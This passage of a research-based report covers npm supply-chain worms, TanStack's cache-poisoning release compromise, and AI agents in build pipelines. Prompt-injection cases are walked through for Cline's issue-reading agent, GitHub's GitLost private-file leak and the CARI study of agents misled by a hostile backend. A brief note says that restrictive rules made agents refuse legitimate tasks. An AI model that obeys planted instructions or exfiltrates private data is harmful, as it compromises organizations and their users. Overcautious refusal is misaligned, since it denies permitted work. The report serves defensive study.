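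Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) reports that the first wave compromised about 180 packages. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports that GitHub removed more than 500 compromised packages, which may include some found later or hit by related attacks. GitHub stopped the spread by removing these packages and blocking uploads that contained known signs of the malware.

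The second wave began on 24 November. The attackers got in through pipelines that ran code from outsiders' pull requests and gave that code access to the project's credentials. The first poisoned packages belonged to AsyncAPI, a project for describing how programs exchange messages. Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 poisoned packages in 1,092 versions. The worm could poison up to 100 packages per token and needed no instructions from a central server, because each copy contained everything required to make the next. It also included a way for the attackers to control infected machines remotely, but Datadog saw no sign that they had used it.

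If the worm found no way to spread or to send out what it had stolen, it tried to delete the user's personal files. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calls this the strongest real-world evidence for fast spread combined with a destructive payload, but notes that Datadog's analysis doesn't show the deletion happened on every infected machine.

Several organizations stopped the main outbreak within a day. The software company PostHog had deleted its poisoned packages and revoked the tokens used to publish them by 9:30 UTC, and Postman had withdrawn its own poisoned packages by 11:30. npm removed AsyncAPI's at 11:46. Datadog saw the last new poisoned package at 18:00 and suspects that npm had blocked further ones by then.

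### What the November numbers count

Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) and Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* analyse the data that the worm published in its victims' names. Together with Datadog's count, they give these figures for the second wave:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 796 | Packages that the worm poisoned |
| Over 20 million | Ordinary weekly downloads of those packages |
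| Over 30,000 | Public repositories where the worm put stolen data, many with duplicates |
| Over 12,000 | Distinct machines that ran the worm |
| Up to 400,000 | Different strings that looked like secrets |
| About 10,000 | Strings among them that a scanner confirmed as working credentials |

The download figure measures how popular the packages are. It counts old, clean versions and, as with LiteLLM, repeated downloads by automated builds. Twenty million downloads a week is about 120,000 an hour, and a month of infections reached only about a tenth that many machines. Popularity still matters, since two widely used packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, accounted for more than 60% of infections. Most of the 36 exposures that ramimac had confirmed in the September wave by 19 September also came from two packages.

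Counts of the repositories the worm created differ because researchers used different sources. Datadog found over 14,000 in a public archive of GitHub activity, while Wiz also queried GitHub directly and found more than 25,000 on the first day. Wiz estimates that the archive captures about half of all activity. Neither figure is the number of victims, because one machine could produce several repositories. When the worm found no GitHub token on a machine, it published the data through an earlier victim's account, so a company's secrets could appear in an account unconnected to it.

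Techzine's *Shai-Hulud 2.0’s impact appears vast as NPM ecosystem struggles to cope* reports that approximately 400,000 raw secrets "were stolen", but that count includes everything the worm kept because it matched a credential's format. Only about 2.5% passed a check that they worked, and more than half of those were very short-lived tokens, of which just 25 were still valid on 1 December. Wiz estimates that hundreds of secrets in total were still valid at that point, which is still a large number given what one token can reach.

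More than 60% of the leaked npm tokens still worked a week after the outbreak. By 28 December, their owners or npm had revoked over 90% of them. npm probably revoked some of these when it cancelled an entire class of tokens on 9 December. About half of the leaked cloud credentials still worked at the end of December. Like the website owners in Demir and colleagues' study, many victims had not revoked publicly exposed credentials.

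### Infections after the packages were gone

Removing the packages from npm didn't end the infections. Between 25 November and 24 December, the worm created 100 to 200 new repositories a day. Wiz traced more than 90% of these cases to a poisoned AsyncAPI extension for code editors. The extension store had replaced the poisoned version with an older one, but editors automatically install only newer versions, so those that had the poisoned version kept it. After AsyncAPI released a clean version with a higher number on 24 December, new cases fell to a few a day.

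About 5% of the late cases came from package proxies and local caches, which store copies of outside packages. Some kept supplying malicious copies for weeks after npm had deleted the originals. Companies often use a proxy to control which outside code comes in, but a proxy that doesn't delete packages removed from the public registry keeps any malicious code it has already fetched.

Stolen credentials extended the damage beyond npm. The makers of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet, had two sets of credentials stolen: a GitHub token with administrator rights over their organization and the credentials for publishing their browser extension. On 25 December, they reported that a malicious update to the extension had led to thefts of $7 million. They said they had "high confidence" that the incident was likely related to the November worm.

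### How many strangers an installation trusts

Zimmermann and colleagues had measured the conditions for such a worm seven years earlier. They traced the direct and indirect dependencies among the 676,539 packages on npm in April 2018. The average package depended directly on 2.8 others, but installing it meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. Any one of these maintainers could have put malicious code into the installation.

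The researchers also measured each package's reach, meaning the number of other packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others. A maintainer's reach combined the reach of all the packages that person could publish. 391 maintainers each reached more than 10,000 packages, and 20 well-chosen maintainers together reached more than half of npm. The researchers estimated that thoroughly vetting about 140 maintainers would halve the risk from compromised accounts.

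These figures cover only part of a worm's potential reach, because they count every package that depends on a maintainer's code but not the tokens stored on machines that install it. Shai-Hulud could use such a token to reach packages that don't depend on that code. However, a dependency doesn't guarantee infection, because a project may have pinned a clean version.

A larger and more recent study, *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1,077,946 packages, about a quarter of those on npm in September 2023. Of the packages analysed, 61.3% relied on at least one other package, and 21.6% had a known security flaw somewhere among their dependencies. The second figure counts flaws rather than worms, but it shows how often packages inherit problems from the code they depend on. The study doesn't repeat the count of trusted maintainers, so the average of 39 still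 dates from 2018.

*Pinning Is Futile* (2025) simulates malicious updates on a network of 1,566,434 packages and 7,873,239 direct dependencies. It also explains that the author of an npm package can fix the versions of its direct dependencies, but cannot fix the versions of indirect dependencies for people who install the package. This makes pinning harder on npm than in the invented company with 12 repositories, though a company can still lock all the versions in its own software.

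### What npm changed

In September 2025, GitHub planned to allow only three ways of publishing to npm: by hand with two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity; with tokens that expire after seven days; and by *trusted publishing*. In trusted publishing, npm verifies a pipeline's identity and issues it a short-lived credential, so there is no stored token to steal. In the formula, the plan mainly lowers *q*, the share of machines with a useful token.

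GitHub introduced the changes in stages, starting with milder ones. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) announced that new publishing tokens would last at most 90 days, while existing ones would keep their expiry dates for the time being. In early November, GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) set 19 November as the date for revoking all of the older "classic" tokens. GitHub revoked them on 9 December, according to its *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025). The worm had returned on 24 November, between the two dates. Keeping to the original date might have slowed it but probably wouldn't have stopped it, because the newer tokens could also publish packages.

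After December, developers who logged in to npm got a two-hour session. Pipelines could still use a stored token for up to 90 days, and the token's owner could let it skip two-factor authentication (2FA). On 19 May 2026, after another wave of worms, npm cancelled every existing publishing token that skipped 2FA, according to a Socket report summarised in VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* (2026). Maintainers could still create new tokens that skipped 2FA. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) announced that such tokens could no longer create further tokens or add maintainers. They will be able to publish directly until January 2027, according to The Hacker News (2026).

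Other changes reduce *n*, the number of machines on which a poisoned package runs. GitHub (2026) describes npm 12, a new version of the npm installer that runs installation scripts only if the user approves them. GitHub's update service, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing a new version of a package, except for security fixes. Maintainers can also use *staged publishing*, where a pipeline submits a release and a person approves it with 2FA before anyone can install it.

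Even trusted publishing can leave an unnecessary opening if someone sets it up and never uses it. Since October 2026, npm has cancelled any new configuration that isn't used to complete a release within 48 hours, according to *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* (Smith, 2026).

### Later attacks on the same system

The new rules made some attacks harder, but attackers found ways around them. In June 2026, an attacker took over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used the company's pipelines to release at least 32 malicious packages. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reports that these pipelines had requested short-lived credentials. The packages also carried valid *provenance*, a signed record of which repository and pipeline built them. The record was accurate because the malware had gone through Red Hat's pipeline. The TanStack compromise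 of May 2026 had also used a project's legitimate release process to attack its users. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) discovered malicious versions of packages from AsyncAPI, which had been compromised before.

On 4 August 2026, an attacker took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a popular storage library, and released a version poisoned with a worm called ChainDrop. The release had valid provenance (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). The worm then spread by the older route, stealing npm tokens and republishing other packages, much as Shai-Hulud had done. It targeted every other package the maintainer could publish (Elastic, 2026). Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counted 444 poisoned packages in under four hours.

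This happened eleven weeks after npm cancelled the existing tokens that skipped 2FA. ChainDrop also started from an installation script of the kind that npm 12 blocks by default, but this protects only people who have upgraded. So ChainDrop succeeded partly because of weaknesses that npm had decided to remove but had not yet removed for everyone. Its first step is harder for npm to prevent, because whoever controls a maintainer's GitHub account can change the code before a trusted pipeline releases it.

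ChainDrop also shows how far downloads can exceed detected infections. The affected packages had about two billion downloads a month, while Unit 42 (2026) detected the worm running in 10 environments. Ten is a minimum, since Unit 42 can't see every machine, but the download count doesn't measure infections.

### An AI agent with the same credentials

An AI agent that holds a maintainer's npm token can publish the same packages as a worm that steals it. Shai-Hulud reached hundreds of packages with a fixed program that couldn't reason about what it found and had serious bugs. For example, its code for collecting cloud secrets apparently failed every time. An agent with the right to publish could do damage on the first step without exceptional hacking skills.

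A misaligned agent that released a harmful change to a package could affect everyone who installed it, without stealing anything. To spread like Shai-Hulud, the agent would also have to collect credentials from other people's machines and use them, which goes far beyond misusing the access its operators gave it. The 2025 waves don't show how likely an agent is to do this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* likewise warns against treating a conventional worm as evidence of an epidemic driven by AI models.

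Agents can also be victims. An agent that installs a poisoned package while fixing a bug runs the same script a human developer would, and exposes any credentials it can reach. Wiz found that only 23% of infections in November were on developers' machines. Many of the others were on build servers, where packages install without anyone watching. ChainDrop also searched for the credentials of AI coding tools.

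Some defences would work less well against an agent than against a worm. In September 2025, GitHub could block uploads that showed signs of known malware because the worm's copies resembled each other. An agent that wrote a different harmful change for each package might leave no common sign. Revoking the agent's token would still stop further releases. Staged publishing would also require a person's approval, unless the agent had access to that person's second factor.

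## The TanStack compromise: one repository that publishes many packages

The 2025 worms spread with tokens that people had left on their machines. On 11 May 2026 an attacker released malicious versions of 42 npm packages within six minutes, without stealing anyone's npm token. The packages all belonged to TanStack, a popular collection of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. They came from the same repository, so the attacker had to take over only one release pipeline.

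### Why companies keep their code in one repository

A monorepo is a single repository that holds many projects or packages. The best-known example is Google's, which *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository* (Potvin and Levenberg, 2016) describes as it stood in 2015. It held about two billion lines of code, and 95% of Google's software developers used it. On a typical workday, people made 16,000 changes to it and automated systems made another 24,000.

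Monorepos are attractive mainly because they make it easier to change code that other code depends on. If a library has its own repository, its maintainers release a new version and wait for other projects to adopt it, and those projects may end up needing incompatible versions. Google's monorepo normally has only one version of each library. An engineer can change a library and everything that uses it in a single step, and the new code goes into the final products without a separate update. The invented company's library with automatic updates works similarly on a small scale. In both cases, a bad change can also spread without anyone downstream accepting it.

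Google therefore checks changes before they enter the repository. Most developers can propose a change almost anywhere, but each directory's owners, usually the people who work on it, decide whether to accept it. Google also expects a colleague to review all code first. Automated tests run on every change, and owners can add their own tests for their directories. New versions of a few core libraries go through extra testing before other code can use them.

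Google can also restrict access to individual files, but all its full-time engineers could see more than 99% of the files. An agent with an ordinary engineer's account could have read nearly everything, but would have needed an owner's approval for most changes.

Potvin and Levenberg write that the single-repository model is "not for everyone" and would poorly suit companies whose teams hide much of their code from each other. Google itself kept the Android operating system in more than 800 separate repositories. Their article is mainly about productivity and contains little about attackers.

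### From a stranger's proposal to a release

TanStack published 295 npm packages from several repositories. The compromise affected only the repository for its Router and Start products, according to Centraleyes' *The TanStack Breach and the Fragility of Trusted Code*. That repository published at least 42 packages, about 14% of the total.

Tanner Linsley, one of TanStack's maintainers, explained the attack in a *Postmortem* (2026) the same day. It began with a pull request from an account that had no rights in the repository. From there, three connections led to npm:

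1. One of TanStack's workflows measured how a proposed change would affect the size of its packages. It built and ran an outsider's code automatically, without waiting for a maintainer's approval.
2. This workflow shared a cache with the release pipeline. A cache stores downloaded packages so that later builds start faster. At 11:29 UTC the workflow saved a cache that the outsider's code had altered.
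3. At 19:15 a maintainer merged somebody else's harmless fix, which started the release pipeline. The pipeline loaded the altered cache and ran the attacker's code. TanStack used trusted publishing, so the pipeline could obtain short-lived credentials for npm, and code running inside it could use them too.

The attacker had closed the pull request almost eight hours before the release, and no maintainer had accepted it. Code review couldn't stop the attack because the malicious code never entered the official source. TanStack's advisory, *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026), explains that the attacker didn't need write access to TanStack's repository, because GitHub also serves code from outsiders' copies of a repository under the original's address. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) had instead concluded that the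 attacker must have had write access.

The workflow's author had seen the danger and tried to give the job that ran outsiders' code read-only permissions, but those permissions don't cover the cache. A reach graph based on the permission settings would have shown no arrow from a pull request to a release, even though a security researcher had described this kind of attack in 2024.

An agent that can only open pull requests has about as much access as this attacker had. If a company's pipelines have the same weakness, the agent could reach every package they release. The attacker also attributed the malicious code to Anthropic's Claude, using an identity that Linsley calls fabricated. The author's name on a change is therefore weak evidence that a particular agent wrote it.

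### Half an hour until someone noticed

The attacker's code broke TanStack's tests, so the pipeline skipped its own publishing step and both runs ended as failures. By then the malicious code had published 84 versions directly to npm, two for each package. Linsley considers the broken tests lucky because they made the attack easier to notice. A more careful attacker might have gone undetected for hours longer.

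TanStack had no alarm for unexpected releases. An outside researcher reported the attack at about 19:50, half an hour after the first batch of releases and 24 minutes after the second. The maintainers confirmed the full list of affected packages by about 21:00. At 21:30 they found the cause, emptied the caches and changed the workflow.

TanStack couldn't remove most of the malicious versions itself, because npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on. The rule prevents other people's software from breaking, but here it left malware available. TanStack could only deprecate the versions, which displays a warning, and ask npm to remove them. Linsley says that relying on npm adds hours during which people can still install the malware. TanStack didn't yet know how many people had installed it.

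### What the provenance certificates proved

The malicious versions carried valid provenance certificates, which are supposed to help users recognise genuine packages. When a pipeline builds a package, GitHub confirms the pipeline's identity to the signing service Sigstore. The resulting signed statement lists the repository, the workflow and a fingerprint of the package, which is a short code computed from its contents. Anyone who downloads the package can check it against the fingerprint.

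The attacker's code used the real pipeline's identity to sign through Sigstore, so its certificates were indistinguishable from genuine ones, according to SLSA (2026), a project that sets security standards for building software. The certificates proved that the packages came from a run of TanStack's release pipeline and that nobody had altered them since, but not that a maintainer had wanted the release, that the packages matched the reviewed source code, or that the code was safe to run.

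A certificate is more useful against a thief who uploads a package from another machine with a stolen token, because the package then has no certificate or one that names the wrong pipeline. In the same campaign, somebody published a malicious version of Mistral AI's Python package, and SafeDep found no matching release in Mistral's repository. A provenance check can catch that kind of mismatch if the project normally publishes certificates and users require them.

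Several reports, including Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* (2026), described the certificates as meeting SLSA's Level 3 for builds. The SLSA project disagrees, because the system that built the packages didn't isolate builds as Level 3 requires. Level 3 requires that one build cannot influence another and that the code being built cannot reach the signing credentials. TanStack's pipeline met neither requirement, and a user who checked only that the signature was valid would not have found this out.

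### 172 packages and 404 versions

The malware searched infected machines for credentials and could republish the victim's own packages, much as the 2025 worms had done. Mend.io's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (2026) counts 172 packages and 403 malicious versions on npm and PyPI over two days, while SafeDep counts 404 versions. The number of packages is a better measure of reach than the number of versions, because one package accounted for 18 versions while each of the 65 packages from the automation company UiPath had only one.

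Even 172 overstates how far the attack spread from TanStack's repository. Semgrep thinks the attackers hit UiPath in a parallel operation, and probably Mistral's Python package too. It thinks the worm infected the JavaScript client for OpenSearch, a widely used search engine, and many smaller packages. If Semgrep is right, the worm reached at most about 65 packages beyond TanStack's own 42.

The campaign, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, had been running since 29 April and had already compromised other packages, including some related to the software company SAP. Heise's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that Socket suspects a group called TeamPCP.

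The malware could also spread without npm. It used a stolen GitHub token to add files to the victim's repositories, and these files ran the malware when someone opened the project in the VS Code editor or in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer's machine could therefore be infected by opening a colleague's repository, without installing an infected package.

Mend.io found that the malware also left a program on the victim's machine that checked every minute whether the stolen GitHub token still worked, and deleted the user's files if it didn't. Victims therefore had to remove this program before revoking the token.

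### How one token reconnected Grafana's repositories

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, kept its code in many separate repositories. The malware ran on its build machines at 19:21 UTC, about a minute after TanStack's first malicious release, according to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026). The company noticed the same day and replaced the credentials it thought were exposed. It missed one credential, in a workflow it had first judged unaffected, according to an earlier Grafana Labs update (2026).

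Three days later an intruder used that credential to copy all of the company's repositories, then demanded a ransom. Grafana Labs refused to pay. Its staff scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering, and an outside investigation found no evidence that anyone had altered the code delivered to users. The intruder didn't reach customers' production systems. But dividing the code into separate GitHub repositories hadn't protected it from copying, because one credential could read all of them.

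After an earlier incident, Grafana Labs had begun separating its public repositories from its private ones and restricting its tokens. It sped up this work after the ransom demand. Each repository had to switch to short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials before normal work could resume, and the company began dividing its repositories among several GitHub organizations.

The attack did not reach as far at OpenAI. The malware ran on two employees' devices and took a limited number of credentials from internal repositories those employees could access, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had misused the credentials. But the repositories also contained the certificates that prove OpenAI's apps are genuine, so the company replaced them and asked all its macOS users to update. OpenAI had been introducing a setting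 that refuses newly published packages. It would have blocked the malware, but the two devices didn't have it yet.

### One repository or many

Splitting a monorepo doesn't necessarily reduce the average damage. Suppose that every release pipeline has a 2% chance per year of being taken over, independently of the others, and that a takeover exposes every package the pipeline publishes. For 42 packages, the two layouts compare as follows:

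| Per year | One repository, one pipeline | 42 repositories, 42 pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing at least one package | 2% | about 57% |
| Chance of losing all 42 | 2% | practically zero |
| Average number of packages lost | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Losses are rarer but larger with a monorepo than with separate repositories. The case for a monorepo is that a team can guard one pipeline better than 42. If the extra attention halves the risk to 1%, the average loss also halves. The case for separate repositories is that losing every package at once may do far more harm than losing the same number one at a time, because users and maintainers can cope more easily with a single bad package.

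The advantage of separate repositories shrinks quickly if something connects them. A single token that can release all 42 packages, with a 2% chance of being stolen, roughly doubles the average loss and brings back the danger of losing all 42 at once. Automatic updates have a similar effect if the packages depend on each other. If every repository copies the same flawed workflow, takeovers are also no longer independent, because an attacker who has broken into one pipeline knows how to break into the rest.

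TanStack's experience offers some support for splitting packages across repositories. GitHub keeps a separate cache for each repository, so the altered cache couldn't affect packages released from TanStack's other repositories. But the attacker may not have tried to compromise those repositories, and Linsley hadn't yet checked whether they had the same weakness. Seven maintainers also had npm credentials that, if stolen, could have exposed just as many packages even if the attacker never accessed the repository.

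No study appears to compare how often attackers compromise monorepos and separate repositories, or how far they get in each. Google's monorepo doesn't settle which is safer, because few organizations could match Google's tools and staff, and TanStack is only one case. A company can get some of the benefits of separation without splitting its code by giving untrusted builds their own cache and letting each group of packages publish only through its own pipeline. At TanStack, a separate cache alone would have stopped the attack from getting from the pull request to the release.

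## AI agents inside build pipelines: Cline and GitHub Agentic Workflows

Cline makes an open-source AI coding tool and had put an AI agent in its pipeline to read users' bug reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could submit. Its attacker probably needed only a sentence in one of these reports, whereas TanStack's attacker, three months later, had to write code and submit it as a proposed change.

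### How a pipeline adds to an agent's access

A pipeline lets an agent indirectly use rights it doesn't hold, which Goel calls privilege amplification. The agent may write a script for the pipeline to run, find a token in the log of a failed job, or start a chain of jobs that ends in a deployment nobody approved. In the pipeline part of Goel's experiment, a script leaked secrets in all ten runs that had no safeguards. That result probably reflects the setup more than the model, since nothing kept the script from reaching the secrets once it ran.

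GitHub runs pipelines in a system called GitHub Actions. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an Actions job shares a single trust domain by default, so any program on the machine can read the same settings and tokens. This suits ordinary automation, where each step does what its author wrote. GitHub warns that the shared domain can create "a large blast radius" if one of the steps is an agent that reads untrusted text. *GitInject* (2026) is a framework for testing agents that read untrusted text and have elevated permissions in live GitHub workflows.

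Someone who adds an agent to an old repository's pipeline may give it write access without meaning to. In February 2023, GitHub made the token that each workflow receives read-only by default for new organizations and repositories, but existing ones had to opt in, according to Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*.

Making a token read-only does not block the shared-cache attack used against TanStack. The security researcher Adnan Khan described this kind of attack in 2024, and attackers used it that December against Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. According to Houwing, the library's own release pipeline loaded the altered cache and built two versions containing a hidden cryptocurrency miner. The attackers then uploaded two more with a publishing token that nobody had revoked. No AI agent was involved, but Cline's case later followed almost the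 same course.

### The tj-actions compromise of March 2025

Most pipelines also run components written by outside developers, and these components have access to the job's secrets. One of them, tj-actions/changed-files, lists the files that a proposed change affects. About 23,000 repositories used it in March 2025, when attackers altered it to print a pipeline's secrets in the log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

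The attack began earlier, in a small component called reviewdog/action-setup. Houwing thinks that compromise most likely exposed the token of the bot account that maintained tj-actions. Through tj-actions, the attack then reached thousands of unrelated pipelines whose owners may never have heard of reviewdog/action-setup.

The security company Endor Labs counted 218 repositories that had exposed secrets, just under 1% of the 23,000. Most of the exposed secrets were GitHub's own short-lived tokens. The potential reach was about a hundred times the actual reach, and much of the difference was due to timing. The altered version was available for less than a day, and many repositories ran no affected job in that time. Others were protected because they had pinned the component.

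### From a public issue to Cline's publishing tokens

On 21 December 2025, Cline added a workflow in which Claude, Anthropic's AI model, read every new *issue* (GitHub's name for a bug report or question) and wrote a first response. Cline's *Post-mortem* reports that the agent started with a GitHub token that could read the code and write to issues but couldn't change the code. The agent could also run commands, and any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue.

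The issue's title went straight into the agent's instructions, so a stranger could write a title that got the agent to run code of their choosing. The agent's machine shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly (daily test) releases. That workflow loaded the cache and held tokens for publishing Cline's command-line program to npm and its editor extension to the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

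Cline's official release workflow didn't use the cache, but every token for publishing the nightly test versions could also publish the official ones. Adnan Khan explains why in *Clinejection*. The two extension stores tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and official extensions under one identity. On npm, the nightly and official versions belonged to the same package.

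Two links in this path should not have existed: the shared cache and the nightly tokens' power over official releases. Neither appears in the agent's own permissions, which look modest apart from command-line access. Cline's post-mortem compares granting that access, in a pipeline that accepts text from strangers, to "giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands there.

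Khan tested the first step on a copy of Cline's repository, where Claude Opus 4.5 followed the planted instructions in every attempt. Khan doesn't report the number of attempts. Newer models may resist better, but an attacker who can open unlimited issues needs only one success.

### A token that nobody revoked

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times, but its developers did not answer. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. By then, someone else had probably broken into the pipeline. Several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February had failed in a way that suggested an altered cache, and on 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold working credentials for npm and OpenVSX.

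Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had revoked every old publishing token. It had actually deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed one still worked, although the page Cline used to check showed no active tokens.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Its only addition was a script that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's machine. About eight hours later, Cline released a clean version and revoked the right token. By then users had downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times, according to the security company StepSecurity (The Hacker News, 2026).

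How the real attack began remains unproven. Khan calls the issue workflow the most obvious way in, but couldn't confirm that the intruder had used it. There is good evidence that someone misused an exposed publishing token, but weaker evidence that a prompt injection exposed it.

Cline stresses that OpenClaw is legitimate software and says it found no theft of user data. The company has reason to play down the incident, but its comparison of the package with the previous version supports its account. The harm could have been far greater. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installations, and its editor extension runs with the developer's full permissions and often updates automatically. Anyone who held the extension tokens before 9 February could have sent malicious code to a large share of those machines. Cline had replaced those tokens correctly, so by 17 February the intruder could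 compromise only the command-line program.

Cline afterwards removed its AI workflows, stopped its release workflows from using a cache, and moved npm publishing to short-lived credentials. It also now checks that revoked credentials have stopped working. Short-lived credentials would have made the leftover token useless, but they don't prevent attacks through the cache, as TanStack found in May. Khan had also recommended removing the agent's access to the command line and publishing nightly versions under a different name with their own tokens.

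### An agent that could read private repositories

GitHub meanwhile developed its own product for this kind of work, GitHub Agentic Workflows. A developer describes a task in plain English, such as sorting new issues, and an AI agent carries it out inside GitHub Actions. GitHub (2026) announced the public preview on 11 June, after a more limited preview that began in February.

The design guards against much of what went wrong at Cline. GitHub assumes the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach, so it keeps tokens out of the agent's container and doesn't let the agent write to GitHub directly. The agent can only propose a comment or a change, which a separate job checks and carries out after the agent has finished. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* also describes separate storage for each level of trust, so that a run that has read a stranger's text can't leave data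 for a more trusted run to pick up.

On 6 July the security company Noma published a way to make such an agent leak private files. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that ran whenever someone was assigned an issue. The agent could read the issue, comment on it, and read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones. In a public repository, Noma's researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a colleague. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

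The agent had permission for both steps, so nobody had to steal a secret. It also didn't need write access to the private repository. The agent linked a public issue to private files, and that link should not have existed. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces part of the workflow's settings, in which the declared permissions were read-only and covered only the public repository. A separate token that the researchers had added gave the agent wider access.

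GitHub's safeguards were running at the time. The AI model refused the request in one wording and carried it out in another, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). The later check on outgoing comments limited what kind of action the agent could take and how often, and it could also remove web addresses and strings that looked like credentials. It would not have caught an ordinary paragraph from a private file, because, as mcp.directory points out, nothing checked the comment's text against its source.

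Noma caused no harm because it used its own repositories, and the leaked file was a short description of a test project. An attacker using the same method could have reached any file that the extra token could read.

### How likely such a leak is in practice

Some developers objected that this was not a flaw in GitHub's product. As mcp.directory reports, they pointed out that the researchers had created a broad token themselves and given it to an agent that answered the public, although GitHub's documentation advises against this. mcp.directory accepts the facts but replies that any demonstration has to set up the conditions it demonstrates. The objection is right that the researchers granted the access themselves, but such access is just as useful to an attacker. The important unknown is how many organizations have given an agent a similar token because it was more convenient than a separate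 one for each repository, and no count seems to exist.

Two other conditions make the attack harder than the headlines suggested. Outsiders can open an issue in most public repositories but usually can't assign it to anyone. In the test, the researchers assigned the issue themselves, although Levi reports that other triggers also worked. GitHub had also introduced a filter in March that limits what agents in public repositories see by default. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) describes the filter as showing them only content with the trust level "approved", which covers content from a repository's owners, members and collaborators, and anything a maintainer has endorsed. A stranger's issue should therefore stay hidden.

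*Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, acknowledges that an agent that sorts incoming issues needs to read what the community writes, and suggests a lower filter setting for that agent. The filter is then weakest where hostile text is most likely to arrive. GitHub Next also states that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". The system records which text came from a private repository but doesn't yet stop the agent from posting it publicly.

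When The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* covered the case in July, GitHub had not changed the code or added the documentation warning that Noma proposed. The product left preview on 28 October, according to Rojas's *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026). InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the product's protections don't cover workflows in which the owner grants direct write permissions or adds custom jobs.

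An organization can remove the link without waiting for GitHub by giving the agent a token for one repository, or by using a setting described in GitHub's *Example* that limits which repositories the agent may read. Goel discusses another option, giving the agent only the rights of the person it is serving. A stranger who can't read a private repository then gains nothing by asking the agent to read it.

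Limiting what the agent can read would help even without an attacker. For example, a customer might ask a harmless question in a public issue, and the agent, trying to be helpful, might answer with a paragraph from a private design document.

### One service that misled ten agents

At Cline and in Noma's test, the misleading text came from outside the organization, but it can also come from a service that developers use every day. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that work on different parts of the same software. One team might run the *backend*, the program that supplies data to the rest of the software, while other teams' agents send it requests and read its replies. The backend is allowed to report its own errors but not to change files on another team's machines. However, an agent that believes the backend's error messages may make those changes for it.

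In one experiment, ten agents worked independently but relied on the same backend, which an attacker controlled. Through it, the attacker misled an average of 84.7% to 98.7% of the agents, depending on the AI model. In the reach graph, every agent that depends on a shared service can add an arrow from that service to whatever the agent's tokens give access to.

The main experiment used a purpose-built application in four programming languages and five AI models. Attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials. A trial counted as a success only if the agent carried out the whole harmful action, rather than just repeating the instruction. Compliance depended heavily on where the text came from. GPT-5.4-mini complied with a planted instruction 8.9% of the time when it found the text in a file and 93.3% of the time when the same text arrived as a reply to something it had just done. Claude Sonnet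 4.5's rate rose from 2.2% to 97.8%. An agent can't simply ignore such replies, because reading error messages is a large part of fixing software.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a real company. Fu and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the backend, and they ran the main tests with a simple research agent on a small application. The attack worked less often against two commercial products, but it still succeeded 61.3% of the time against OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% against Claude Code. The experiment also measured how many agents an attacker could mislead but not how much damage each could do, and one misled agent with an organization-wide token could do more damage than ten with access to a single test repository.

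Even much more resistant agents would leave a problem of numbers. If each agent follows a malicious reply with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* agents does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 10% and agents fail independently, the chance that at least one of ten agents fails is 65%. With fifty agents, it is over 99%. Agents built on the same model are likely to fail together, which lowers the chance of at least one failure but raises the chance that all of them fail.

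Fu and colleagues also tried warning the agents. General advice to be careful had little effect. Explicit rules against particular operations blocked many more attacks, but the agents then also refused many legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest checking, as the agent attempts each sensitive action, whether the service that prompted it has any authority over the file or credential involved, but they haven't built such a check.

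## OpenAI's research environment in 2026: a shared package server

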